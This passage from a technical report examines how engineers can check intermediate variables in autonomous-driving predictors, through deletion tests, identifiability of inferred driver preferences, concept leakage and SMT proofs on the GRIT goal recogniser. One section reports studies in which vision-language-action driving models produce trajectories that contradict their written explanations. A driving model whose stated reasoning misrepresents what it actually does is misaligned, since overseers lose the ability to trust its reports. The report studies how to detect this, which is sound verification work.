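Engineers can also find out what a predictor uses by changing its input. If removing the highway car does not change the forecast for the merging car, the predictor is not using the highway car, even if a probe detects it in the hidden states.

With several neighbours, the effect of removing one can depend on which others are present. Suppose a predictor's error for the merging car is 5 m when it receives no neighbours, 3 m with only the highway car, 5 m with only a distant lorry, and 4 m with both. Adding the highway car reduces the error by 2 m if the lorry is absent and by 1 m if it is present, an average of 1.5 m. Adding the lorry makes no difference on its own and increases the error by 1 m if the highway car is present, so its average contribution is −0.5 m. These averages are Shapley values, and they add up to the 1 m that the two neighbours save together.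 For n neighbours, the value for neighbour i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [e(S) − e(S with i added)],

where e(S) is the error when the predictor receives only the neighbours in S, and the sum covers every group S that leaves out i.

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) applied this method to several predictors, including Trajectron++ and PECNet, taking the value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaging over scenes. On common pedestrian and traffic datasets, including nuScenes, the predictors relied only on the past motion of the road user they were forecasting, although the papers introducing Trajectron++ and PECNet had claimed that these models used interactions. On recordings of a sport, where players constantly react to each other, the predictors did make some use of the other players. The networks could therefore learn interactions,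 but training on the usual datasets did little to encourage this.

Later work found that predictors do respond to neighbouring road users, but often to irrelevant ones. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, CausalAgents, in which people labelled the road users relevant to a forecast. Removing the others could change the forecast dramatically.

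Jost and colleagues computed Shapley values for individual road users. For QEANet, a predictor tested on nuScenes, a few neighbours improved the forecast, but a larger group of them made it worse. The two effects nearly cancelled, so using all the neighbours was only slightly better than using none. The harm was greater on new scenes than on training scenes, which suggests that the network had memorised irrelevant details. The predictors in the study also varied significantly between training runs in how they used neighbours.

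This method probably exaggerates the contrast, because engineers can identify the helpful neighbours only after seeing what the car did. Even if every neighbour shifted the forecast at random, some would shift it towards the truth by luck, and keeping only those would make the predictor look more accurate. The accuracy with only helpful neighbours is therefore a best case that a predictor on the road could not be expected to reach.

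To reduce the harm, Jost and colleagues added a module that learns to discard information about neighbours unless it helps the forecast. The module made the predictors more robust to disturbances and, in many cases, more accurate.

Removing a road user can also create an unrealistic scene. If the merging driver was braking for the highway car, deleting that car leaves a driver who brakes for no reason. The forecast may then change partly because the scene is unrealistic.

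### Driving models that write out their reasoning

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write a short explanation of what the vehicle should do, and output a trajectory for it. The explanation is an intermediate variable that anyone can read. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, that this text may be a rationalisation if a separate part of the model produces the trajectory. These models plan the automated vehicle's own path, so the evidence applies to predictors of other road users only by analogy.

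In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked whether the trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters, follow its text explanations. They ran the model in a simulator that reconstructs real drives and collected 150 explanations, each with a trajectory covering the next 6.4 seconds.

Annotators first judged each explanation without using the trajectory. To count as reliable, an explanation had to match the scene, propose a safe manoeuvre and give a reason that supported the manoeuvre. Of the 150 explanations, 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 included a claim that the images did not support, such as that a car was ahead when it was in the next lane. Explanations were least reliable for the kinds of decision that a merge requires, passing in 16 of 42 cases about changing lane and 3 of 8 about yielding, compared with 40 of 52 about following another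 car.

The annotators then compared the 100 reliable explanations with their trajectories. The trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 cases, just under half of the original 150. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the share in ordinary driving could be quite different.

Seven of the 26 trajectories that were inconsistent with the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although it rests on only nine unsafe trajectories. A perfect consistency check would still miss the two unsafe trajectories that did what the text described.

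Yu and colleagues also tried to automate the comparison by having AI models judge how consistent the text and the trajectory were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted scores of 1 and 2 as inconsistent. When the judges were given only the trajectory's coordinates, they often mistook a bend in the road for a manoeuvre. In one case, the stated plan was to nudge left around a bin, but the trajectory ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's original heading because the lane curved right. Within the lane, the car had moved left as planned, from 1.0 m right of the centre to 0.5 m left of it.

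Adding positions relative to the lane helped all four judges. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 18 of the 26 inconsistencies with 15 false alarms before the change, and 21 with 4 false alarms after it. But the judges received no positions for other vehicles, so they could not properly check a plan such as "keep distance". Speed was also a problem. The driving model makes a new plan ten times a second, and only one of the three judges timed came close to keeping up. That judge raised 22 false alarms.

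A trajectory that is consistent with the text may still not depend on it, because the model could have derived both from the same images. We can again test this by intervening, changing the text while keeping the images the same and checking whether the trajectory changes. Yu and colleagues report that another study, VLADriveBench, intervened on the text and found that it influences the trajectory in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in a model called ORION.

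They also cite Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor input of an earlier model, Alpamayo-R1. Its trajectories deviated 5.3 times as much when the text changed as when it did not. This is weaker evidence, because the disturbance could have changed the text and the trajectory independently. In a third study they cite, Foutter and colleagues found that further training often improved the trajectories of Alpamayo models while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Engineers should therefore repeat the intervention test whenever they retrain a model.

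### What a verifier could claim

Suppose an engineer is writing a safety case for a transformer that predicts merges. A successful probe would support the claim that a hidden state contains the merging car's speed class in scenes like those tested. A failed probe might be more useful. If even flexible probes cannot recover whether the merging car's lane is about to end, and the later layers could receive that information only through the hidden state, then those layers probably cannot take it into account.

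A control vector would support a claim about the output, for example that pushing the hidden state in one direction raises the forecast speed by 10% in the tested scenes. To call that direction "speed", the engineer would also have to show that it does not represent acceleration or vehicle type. Sparse autoencoders offer less evidence so far, because the name given to an entry is a hypothesis until someone changes that entry and measures the effect on the forecast.

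Deletion tests can support the most practical requirement, that removing a parked car 200 m behind the merge must not move the forecast by more than half a metre. Engineers can check this by comparing the forecasts with and without the car. They do not need to know the true future or assign a meaning to any activation. But this tests outputs, so it does not depend on the proposal to inspect intermediate variables.

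If a model writes out its reasoning, a verifier could check whether its trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre. If it doesn't, that would be a good reason to examine the plan more closely or trigger a fallback. A match would not show that the plan is safe, since the text may describe a gap in traffic that isn't there.

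## Whether an inferred variable is what its name says

If a predictor infers a desired speed of 25 m/s, an engineer needs to know whether the driver wants to drive at 25 m/s. The forecast can be accurate even if the inferred speed is wrong, because several desired speeds may lead to the same path. A hidden value is identifiable if the observed behaviour determines it uniquely. If it is not identifiable, more recordings of the same kind will not reveal it.

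Geiger and Straehle ask whether the inferred variables in TGL, their game-based predictor, match their names. They say the question is difficult to answer in general, but they answer it for a much simpler game between two pedestrians.

### Two pedestrians at a crossing

Suppose two people walk at constant speeds along straight paths that cross at a right angle. The first starts 4 m from the crossing and walks at 1.5 m/s, and the second starts 5 m away and walks at 1.2 m/s. When the first reaches the crossing, the second is 1.8 m short of it.

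Each walker wants to keep their distance and to walk at a preferred speed. For the first walker, with speed a₁ and desired speed v₁*, the utility is

u₁ = −1/D − w(a₁ − v₁*)², with D = 5a₁ − 4a₂.

D is the 1.8 m gap multiplied by the first walker's speed, which gives 2.7. The weight w measures how much the walker minds departing from the desired speed. At a local Nash equilibrium, a small change of speed brings no gain, so the slope of the utility is zero:

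5/D² − 2w(a₁ − v₁*) = 0, so v₁* = 1.5 − 0.343/w.

The same steps for the second walker give v₂* = 1.2 + 0.274/w. The desired speeds therefore depend on the weight, which the observer cannot see. The table assumes both walkers have the same weight. The last line of the printed proof has a sign error that would make the first walker's desired speed negative, but the line before it is correct and the proof's conclusion is still correct.

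| Weight w | First walker's desired speed | Second walker's desired speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 m/s | 1.75 m/s |
| 1 | 1.16 m/s | 1.47 m/s |
| 2 | 1.33 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| 4 | 1.41 m/s | 1.27 m/s |

The predicted walk is the same in every row. In the first row, a slow walker hurries to get across and a fast one holds back. In the last row, the first walker simply prefers a faster pace than the second, so an observer can't even tell from the walk which person prefers to walk faster.

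Geiger and Straehle prove the general version. Two observed speeds cannot determine four unknowns (two desired speeds and two weights), so the full set of preferences is not identifiable. If the weights are fixed, the desired speeds are identifiable as long as the solution lies inside its region of joint action. At the edge of the region, a limit sets the speed, so a range of desired speeds can give the same result.

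For highway merges, nobody has proved that all the preferences can be recovered from a driver's path. The path contains many positions, so the number of unknowns doesn't rule this out. But the highway predictor infers each driver's weights as well as the desired speed, which is harder than inferring the desired speed alone. Geiger and Straehle also report that the network inferring individual preferences often starts to overfit before training has found good values for the parameters all drivers share. If the shared gap weight is still wrong at that point, the inferred desired speeds may be compensating for it.

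### When equal forecasts stop being equal

If two sets of preferences predict the same path, it doesn't matter which one is right as long as the situation stays the same.

In the simplified merge from the earlier section on games, the merging driver (driver A) wants to do 25 m/s, has a speed weight of 3, and drives at 25.5 m/s to stay clear of a highway car doing 22.5 m/s. A different driver, B, wants to do only 22.5 m/s but has a speed weight of 0.5, so B is much more willing to speed up. The same calculation as for the pedestrians shows that B also drives at 25.5 m/s. Suppose the highway car is the automated vehicle, and it slows down or leaves the road.

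| Highway car | Driver A's speed | Driver B's speed | Difference in position after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 m/s, as observed | 25.50 m/s | 25.50 m/s | 0 m |
| 20 m/s | 25.18 m/s | 24.15 m/s | 3.1 m |
| Absent | 25.00 m/s | 22.50 m/s | 7.5 m |

A planner needs the second row because it has to account for what the merging driver will do if the automated vehicle slows down. A predictor that has confused A with B will predict this incorrectly, even if its forecasts match every recording in which the highway car held its speed.

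The two drivers also differ about who should go first. With the highway car at 22.5 m/s, A would lose a lot of utility by falling in behind, but B would be exactly as well off behind, at 19.5 m/s, as in front.

A check on the latent would also give different results for A and B. Suppose the merging car is doing 24 m/s and still accelerating. A meets the requirement that the desired speed be no lower than the current speed, and B does not, although their forecasts are identical. The result then depends on which of two equally well-fitting explanations training happened to produce.

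*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides a general way to state the problem, by grouping together all the preferences that a learning method could not tell apart even with unlimited data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every preference in the group gives the same answer for that use. Confusing A with B is harmless when forecasting more merges just like the recorded ones, but not when planning around a driver.

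*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to infer preferences that lead to approximately the right strategic behaviour, which is a more modest goal than recovering a player's exact preferences. It finds that observing one fixed pair of strategies can be insufficient even for this. In traffic, that would be like watching merging drivers respond to only one style of highway driving.

### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

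Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent's wants take the form of a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that the answer is not unique. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists the reasons, for an agent that behaves optimally in a known environment:

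- A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the agent did.
- Multiplying every reward by two changes nothing about the best behaviour.
- The observed behaviour may be optimal under two quite different rewards, like those of drivers A and B.

The last problem is the most serious, but in principle it can be solved by watching the same agent in enough different environments. If an engineer could see the merging driver on an empty road, the driver's speed there, 22.5 or 25 m/s, would settle the question. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity. However, an automated vehicle usually observes a given driver only once, for a few seconds.

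This remedy also assumes that the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that even an observer who knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour.

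Suppose a highway driver always slows down for merging cars. The driver may value courtesy and act on it sensibly, or may hate courtesy and always pick the action that is worst by their own values. Both explanations predict the same driving in every situation, so watching the driver on more roads won't show which is correct.

The second account is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude it if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns the sensible account into the absurd one and adds very little to the program's length. They also expect some other empty explanations, such as a driver who wants nothing and follows a fixed habit, to be shorter than the sensible one. This part of their argument is less formal than the first, since the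 length of a program depends on the programming language.

They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about how people plan, which behaviour alone cannot supply. A predictor with a game layer does this by assuming that each driver's path is a local equilibrium, which rules out the absurd explanations. But the inferred preferences can still be wrong if real drivers regularly depart from this assumption.

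### Drivers who misjudge each other

Drivers can misunderstand each other, but most methods for inferring preferences in games assume that the drivers know what each other wants and that only the observer does not. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes a car that wants to move into a lane occupied by another car. Each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants, so both drive too cautiously and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that they understand each other might conclude that both want to stay in their lanes.

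The inferred target lane would then be wrong, although it is consistent with everything that has happened so far. The error would show up only later, when the cars changed lanes after all.

Khan and colleagues instead infer what each driver wants and what each driver thinks the others want. For games with linear motion and quadratic costs, they prove a lower bound on the simpler method's error that depends on how much the drivers' understandings of the game differ. In a synthetic driving example, their method found the misunderstandings that the simpler one missed.

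The extra realism makes identification harder. With two drivers, the observer has to infer four sets of preferences instead of two, and the search may stop at a local optimum. Khan and colleagues also point out that the data can't improve an estimate of a driver's belief if a small change in that belief wouldn't alter the driver's behaviour.

### Latents that nobody labelled

The results so far concern variables inside an assumed model of driving. Some designers hope to avoid assuming a model by training a network to describe the data with a few independent latent variables, then working out what each one means. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each latent variable corresponds to one underlying factor, such as desired speed or preferred gap.

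Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that learning such a representation without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data. A small example shows why. Suppose that desired speed and preferred gap, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, are independent and normally distributed across drivers. Call them s and g. A network could use them as its two latents, or it could use

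p = (s + g)/√2 and q = (s − g)/√2.

These mixtures are also independent and normally distributed, and the rest of the network can recover s and g from them. Both versions therefore give the same forecasts and have latents with the same statistics, so we cannot use the unlabelled recordings to tell them apart. But p has no sensible name, and a limit on p is not a limit on speed.

In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues found that training could enforce the intended properties, such as independence, but that they could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree, so an engineer who reports a high score should say which measure produced it.

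The impossibility result does not apply directly to a network whose latents feed a fixed equation, because the equation provides the kind of assumption that the theorem shows is necessary. In the predictor by Neumeier and colleagues, for example, mixing the acceleration with another latent would spoil the forecast. How far the acceleration latent can be trusted depends on how well the equation describes the car's motion.

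### Leakage through a named variable

Labels allow a variable to be checked against its intended meaning during training, but the variable may still carry information that the labels don't describe. Suppose a predictor has a concept layer, as the driving network CW-Net does, and one of its concepts is "merging car is accelerating". It outputs 0.91 for accelerating cars that will go first and 0.88 for accelerating cars that will yield. A person would read both values as a confident "yes", but the next layer can use the difference of 0.03 to predict the merging order. This is leakage, because information about the order reaches the output through a variable named after acceleration.

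Leakage undermines a check on the variable, because an engineer could verify that the concept is correct for every car in a test set and still learn nothing about why the predictor favours one order.

One measure compares what the true label c reveals about an outcome Y with what the label and the network's value ĉ reveal together:

leakage = H(Y | c) − H(Y | c, ĉ).

H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, in bits. If half of the accelerating cars go first, knowing that a car is accelerating leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the order. Also knowing whether the concept value is 0.91 or 0.88 leaves none, so 1 bit has leaked. In practice, engineers can train two small classifiers to predict the order, one from the true labels and the other from the labels plus the concept values. On new examples of accelerating cars, the first classifier would be right half the time and the second every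 time.

A quicker test is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 and measure how much worse the forecasts become. A large drop in accuracy shows that the predictor relies on the fractional part of the values. It does not prove leakage, because a value of 0.6 may reflect real uncertainty about a car that is hard to see, and rounding discards that information too. Engineers can also replace the concept values with the true labels. If this makes the forecasts worse, the later layers were probably using information other than what the concepts' names describe.

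These tests could show whether leakage explains how CW-Net ranked paths so well with concept values that were often wrong.

Leakage is more likely when the concept layer is trained together with the rest of the network, because any extra information it passes on can reduce the final error. Training the concept layer first and then freezing it prevents the final error from influencing its values, but they may still contain extra information.

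Desired speed in a game-based predictor has no labels, so training can use it for any correction that improves the forecasts. For example, a loaded lorry accelerates slowly, but the merging game has no term for engine power, so the network can forecast lorries better by inferring low desired speeds for them. The inferred speed would then partly reflect the vehicle's weight, and a driver who wants to do 25 m/s might appear to want 20.

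### Recovering preferences that are known

In a simulation, researchers choose the drivers' preferences, so they can compare the inferred values with the true ones. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) does this for two vehicles that must avoid each other on the way to their goals. Each vehicle has five weights, which cover reaching the goal, keeping away from the other vehicle, and avoiding high speed, sharp turns and hard acceleration. Peters and colleagues computed the equilibrium paths, added random errors to the observations to produce 40 sequences at each of 22 noise levels, and estimated the weights from each of the 880 sequences.

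Each driver's weights are scaled to sum to one, because only their proportions matter. The error is one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated lists of weights. This measure is fairly lenient. For a driver with two weights of 0.5, an estimate of 0.6 and 0.4 has an error of only 0.02.

Both the new method and an older one recovered the true weights without noise, but the older method quickly got worse when noise was added. In 104 of the 880 cases, its estimates described a game that could not be solved properly, and this rose to 218 when it did not have the vehicles' speeds. The new method had no such failures and was more accurate throughout. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters and Rubies-Royo, 2023) extended the approach to learning during an encounter and again reported a close match with the true preferences.

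These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were easy. Peters and colleagues gave each driver in a scenario one set of true weights, so the 880 sequences test resistance to noise and not the ability to tell different drivers apart. Each sequence lasted 25 seconds, whereas a predictor may have only one or two seconds at a ramp. The method also assumed the form of game that generated the data, so it was not tested on drivers who behave differently.

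In a second experiment, with five vehicles on a highway, hiding the speeds hardly changed the older method's error in the weights but made its forecasts of position much worse. Peters and colleagues explain that some weights affect the path more than others. A single score for how well a method recovers preferences can therefore hide the error that affects safety.

*Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) infers a probability distribution over a driver's preferences instead of a single best value. Its network learns from unlabelled encounters which preferences are common, then uses the driver's recent motion to narrow them down. As with the game-based predictor above, the network is trained through a game solver, so its outputs have to act as preferences.

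The test used a simulated intersection where another driver would either turn left or go straight, and a robot had to infer the driver's goal. The table shows how often the robot collided when the driver turned left. A collision here means coming closer than the smallest distance in any run where the robot knew the goal.

| What the robot assumed about the driver's goal | Driver goes first | Robot goes first |
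|---|---|---|
| A distribution over goals | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most probable goal in that distribution | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| The goal that best fits the observed motion | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| A random goal from the learned distribution, never updated | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Using the best-fitting goal was hardly safer than guessing at random. Early in the encounter, a wide range of goals fit the motion about equally well, and the fitting method wrongly selected one straight ahead. The better methods used the same motion but also took into account how common each goal was. Those frequencies came from simulated traffic with the same mix of goals as the test, so they would be less reliable at an unfamiliar junction.

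### Situations that hide a preference

Liu and colleagues also simulated a driver following the robot in a single lane. The driver's desired speed came from one of two groups, centred on 6 and 14 m/s. When the robot drove fast, the driver could travel at the desired speed, and the network inferred that speed with little uncertainty. When the robot drove slowly, a driver who wanted to go faster was stuck behind it. A wide range of desired speeds then produced the same motion, and the network correctly returned a broad distribution.

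Whether desired speed is identifiable therefore depends on the traffic as well as the model. Wang and Delle Monache (2021) make the same distinction in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, which studies four standard models of how a driver follows the car in front. In theory, the distance between the cars is enough to determine the parameters locally in all four models, for almost any starting conditions and almost any motion of the leading car. But in the specific situation they tested, two of the models had different sets of parameter values that the data could not distinguish. When the leading car holds a steady speed, for example, it may be possible to infer the driver's preferred distance but not how hard they would brake.

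Other evidence can sometimes help when a car's motion doesn't reveal the variable. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* adds camera images to the method of Liu and colleagues and reports that they reduce uncertainty when the motion is uninformative or missing. A turn signal can reveal where a driver is heading before the car moves, but no similar external cue shows the driver's desired speed.

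### Why traffic recordings have no ground truth

None of these comparisons is possible with ordinary recordings. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) notes that agents' objectives are private in practice, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour. Judging the inferred values against the same behaviour only tests the forecast again. A good fit is also weak evidence that the values are correct, as the intersection study by Khakpour and colleagues showed.

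An inferred goal is easier to check than an inferred desired speed or weight on keeping distance. A recording eventually shows which exit a car took, so engineers can score the inferred goal against it, except when the driver changed their mind. Recordings don't show what speed a driver wanted or how much weight they gave to keeping their distance.

Engineers could collect partial substitutes for desired speed. They could record the speed a car settles at once the road ahead is clear, record the cruise-control setting in cars whose owners agree to share it, or ask drivers on a test track to aim for 27 m/s. Each of these measures something slightly different from the variable in the model. Drivers who reach a clear road may not be typical of those who merge in dense traffic, where the prediction matters most.

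### Tests a developer could run

Several tests would show how much trust a named variable deserves, even without the true values:

1. **Look for preferences that trade off.** A predictor trained through a game solver already computes how each preference affects the solution. In the simplified merge, raising driver A's speed weight by 0.06 and the desired speed by 0.01 m/s leaves the path unchanged, so that merge cannot determine both.
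2. **Hold the variable fixed and refit the rest.** Engineers can set the desired speed to 23, 24, 25 and 26 m/s in turn and adjust the other preferences each time. If the forecast error barely changes, the recordings say little about the desired speed.
3. **Train the predictor several times from different random starting points.** If the versions make the same forecasts but infer different desired speeds for the same cars, the values are not reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the versions share the same assumptions.
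4. **Recover known preferences from simulated drivers who break the model's assumptions.** Some could react late, misjudge each other or drive lorries with little power. These runs also allow a direct test for leakage, since the true desired speed is available.
5. **Use the value in a second situation.** An engineer can infer a driver's desired speed during a merge and use it to forecast the same car's speed on the open road a minute later. This would distinguish driver A from driver B, whose merges look identical.

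If the variable fails the second test, one option is to fix the weights at agreed values, which is how the pedestrians' desired speeds become identifiable. The inferred value is then the desired speed of a driver assumed to have those weights. Any requirement on the variable should state that assumption, because different weights could turn a pass into a failure without changing the forecast.

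## Proving properties of an intermediate variable

Some of the clearest published proofs about an intermediate variable concern drivers' goals. Brewitt and colleagues designed GRIT (Goal Recognition with Interpretable Trees) so that software could prove statements about the probability GRIT assigns to each goal.

### How GRIT infers a goal

One of the places they studied is Heckstrasse, a T-junction in Germany. A car arriving from the west can go straight on or turn left, and the road has a marked lane for each. GRIT infers the driver's goal in four steps:

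1. It lists the goals the car can legally reach, from a map on which engineers have marked the possible goals by hand.
2. For each goal, it computes nine features: the distance to the goal, whether the car is in the correct lane for it, the car's speed, acceleration and angle within the lane, and the distance and speed of the vehicle in front and of any oncoming vehicle.
3. A decision tree turns these features into a likelihood, a score between 0 and 1 for how well they fit the goal.
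4. Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with how common each goal is.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. GRIT starts with a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight after each answer. In the tree for going straight on at Heckstrasse, a car in the correct lane gets a weight of 1.97. If it also points more than 0.05 radians (about 3°) to the left, a further weight of 0.30 brings the likelihood to about 0.29. An engineer can read these weights as an explanation in which the lane is evidence that the driver will go straight on, but the angle is evidence of a left turn.

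The weights come from counts of training examples. Suppose 800 of 1,000 recorded examples went straight on. If 40 of those and 30 of the other 200 give the same answers to every question, they all reach the same leaf, the end of a path through the tree. This leaf contains 5% of the straight-on examples and 15% of the others, so its likelihood for going straight on is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25. Brewitt and colleagues also smooth the counts slightly so that a leaf with few examples doesn't get an extreme value.

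Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal g, given the features x:

P(g | x) = L(x | g)P(g) / Σ L(x | g′)P(g′)

L is the likelihood from the tree, P(g) is the prior (the goal's frequency in the training data), and the sum is over all possible goals. In the example, if the left-turn tree gives 0.75, the probability of going straight on is 0.25 × 0.8/(0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2), or 57%. This matches the 40 out of 70 examples in the leaf.

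### Turning a tree into logic

One reasonable requirement is that if a car is in the left-turn lane, turning left should have the highest probability. To prove it, Brewitt and colleagues translate the trees into logic. Each question or leaf n in a tree gets a variable Nₙ, which is true if the car's features lead there. The variable for the first question is always true. If Dₙ stands for "the answer at n is yes", the next two variables are

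N_yes = Nₙ and Dₙ

N_no = Nₙ and not Dₙ.

Under another rule, reaching a leaf sets the likelihood to that leaf's value. Bayes' rule is added as an equation, along with the condition that features such as speed have the same value in every goal's tree.

The last step is to add the opposite of the requirement, namely that the car is in the left-turn lane and turning left does not have the highest probability. Z3, an SMT solver, then searches for feature values that satisfy all these constraints. If none exist, no input can break the requirement, which proves it. Otherwise, Z3 returns the values it found as a counterexample.

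This is possible because the trees are small. Brewitt and colleagues allow at most seven questions in a row, so a tree has at most 128 leaves, and two trees have at most 16,384 pairs of leaves. Every car that reaches the same pair gets the same probabilities. A finite number of cases therefore covers infinitely many possible speeds and angles, and Z3 can rule out many of the cases together. Checking a requirement took an average of 65.2 milliseconds per tree.

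### What the solver proved

Brewitt and colleagues trained 47 trees, one for each combination of a goal and a manoeuvre type, such as a left turn, at three junctions and a roundabout. The first four requirements in the table apply only to Heckstrasse, and the last two apply to all 47 trees.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| In the left-turn lane, turning left is the most probable goal | Proof |
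| In the straight-on lane, going straight on is the most probable goal | Counterexample |
| In the straight-on lane, going straight on has a probability above 0.2 | Proof |
| The most probable goal doesn't become less probable as the distance to the goals shrinks | Counterexample |
| Being in the correct lane for a goal never lowers its likelihood, if the other features stay the same | Proof for 43 trees |
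| If a car has stopped, an oncoming vehicle never lowers the likelihood of a goal on the far side of that vehicle's lane | Proof for 44 trees |

The last requirement is there because an oncoming vehicle gives the driver a reason to wait. When no vehicle is approaching, stopping is evidence that the driver is heading somewhere else.

The formula for this requirement is narrower than the English version. It represents an oncoming vehicle by a distance of exactly 20 m and the absence of one by a distance of 100 m. The proofs therefore don't cover, for example, an oncoming vehicle 30 m away, where the tree might reach a different leaf. Checking every distance below 100 m would need only a small change to the formula, although more trees might fail.

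### A counterexample in numbers

The counterexample for the straight-on lane shows how the probabilities arise. The car is stationary, with an acceleration of −1, and points 0.03 radians (less than 2°) to the left. Another stationary vehicle is 33 m ahead. The goal is 78 m away if the car goes straight on and 57 m away if it turns left.

| | Straight on | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.049 | 0.924 |
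| Probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The likelihoods favour a left turn by 19 to 1, but the probabilities favour it by only 4 to 1. The difference comes from the priors. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the probabilities is the ratio of the likelihoods multiplied by the ratio of the priors, so

prior for straight on / prior for left turn = (0.2014/0.7985)/(0.04874/0.9242) ≈ 4.8.

GRIT's prior probability for going straight on is therefore almost five times its prior for turning left. If the two priors were equal, the probability of going straight on would be only 5%.

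The proof that this probability always exceeds 0.2 therefore depends on the local traffic. The counterexample is just above the limit, at 0.2014. If left turns became more common and engineers updated the priors, the requirement would fail. Rerunning the proof would take a fraction of a second, but someone would have to remember to do it.

The counterexample is also physically impossible, because a stationary car can't slow down any further. Z3 considers every combination of values that the constraints allow, and no constraint linked speed to acceleration. Engineers could add one, but the problem might remain, because a car can brake while moving forward at 0.1 m/s, and it would get the same probabilities if it reached the same leaves.

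### Deciding whether the model or the requirement is wrong

Brewitt and colleagues conclude that GRIT was right about this car and that their requirement was wrong. They think a slow car that is braking and pointing left well before the junction may well be about to turn left, even from the straight-on lane. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the angle is tiny and the driver may be waiting for the stationary vehicle ahead.

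They argue more convincingly against the requirement that the most probable goal should not become less probable as the car gets closer. If a car points left early on, a left turn looks likely. If it then continues without changing lane, the prediction should become less certain, because the driver is no longer behaving as if they want to turn left. The requirement is wrong because early evidence doesn't always point to the true goal.

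Their defence of the four trees that failed the correct-lane requirement is less convincing. In one counterexample, a car is in the wrong lane to turn but is driving slowly. They argue that the driver may have slowed down to turn, so a high likelihood of turning makes sense. But the tree failed the requirement because it gave an equally slow car in the correct lane a lower likelihood, and slowing down doesn't explain that difference. A possible cause is that the tree checks speed only for cars in the wrong lane, which would be a flaw in the tree. They don't explain the three failures of the oncoming-vehicle requirement.

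A failed proof therefore leads to an investigation, and the investigators may be inclined to excuse their own model. They can also weaken a requirement until it passes. After the straight-on requirement failed, Brewitt and colleagues instead proved that the probability was above 0.2, but did not say why 0.2 would be enough.

It is better to base the limit on how the vehicle uses the probability. If its planner prepares for every goal with a probability of at least 0.1, a proof that the probability of the car going straight on always exceeds 0.2 guarantees that the planner will prepare for that goal. This ties the requirement to the vehicle's behaviour and lets engineers set the limit before they know whether the model will pass.

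### Goals when part of the road is hidden

GRIT assumes that the automated vehicle can see all the surrounding traffic. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) describes a successor, OGRIT, that allows for buildings and other vehicles blocking the view. For each feature that may be unavailable, OGRIT adds a yes-or-no feature indicating whether it is missing. A tree can test the speed of an oncoming vehicle, for example, only after checking that the relevant stretch of road is visible. This rule guarantees, without a separate proof, that the output never depends on a missing value.

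OGRIT also uses one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout, and applies each tree at every location. It gives all goals equal priors, so its proofs don't depend on how common each goal is at a particular junction.

The paper tests three requirements with Z3 and proves two. The first proof shows that at a junction where a car can go straight on or exit left, hiding the oncoming traffic never makes OGRIT's goal prediction more certain. The second concerns a roundabout where drivers rarely take the fourth exit, which leads back the way they came. It shows that a goal's likelihood is no higher when OGRIT's input identifies the goal as the fourth exit than when the exit number is hidden. This proof covers only cars that are exactly 50 m from the exit and pointing straight along their lane.

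The requirement that failed was about a car waiting at a junction. A right turn into the main road should be more probable when oncoming traffic is hidden than when the road is visibly clear, because a hidden car could explain the wait. Z3 found a counterexample in which another car was stopped 8.5 m ahead, which would explain the wait whether or not oncoming traffic was hidden.

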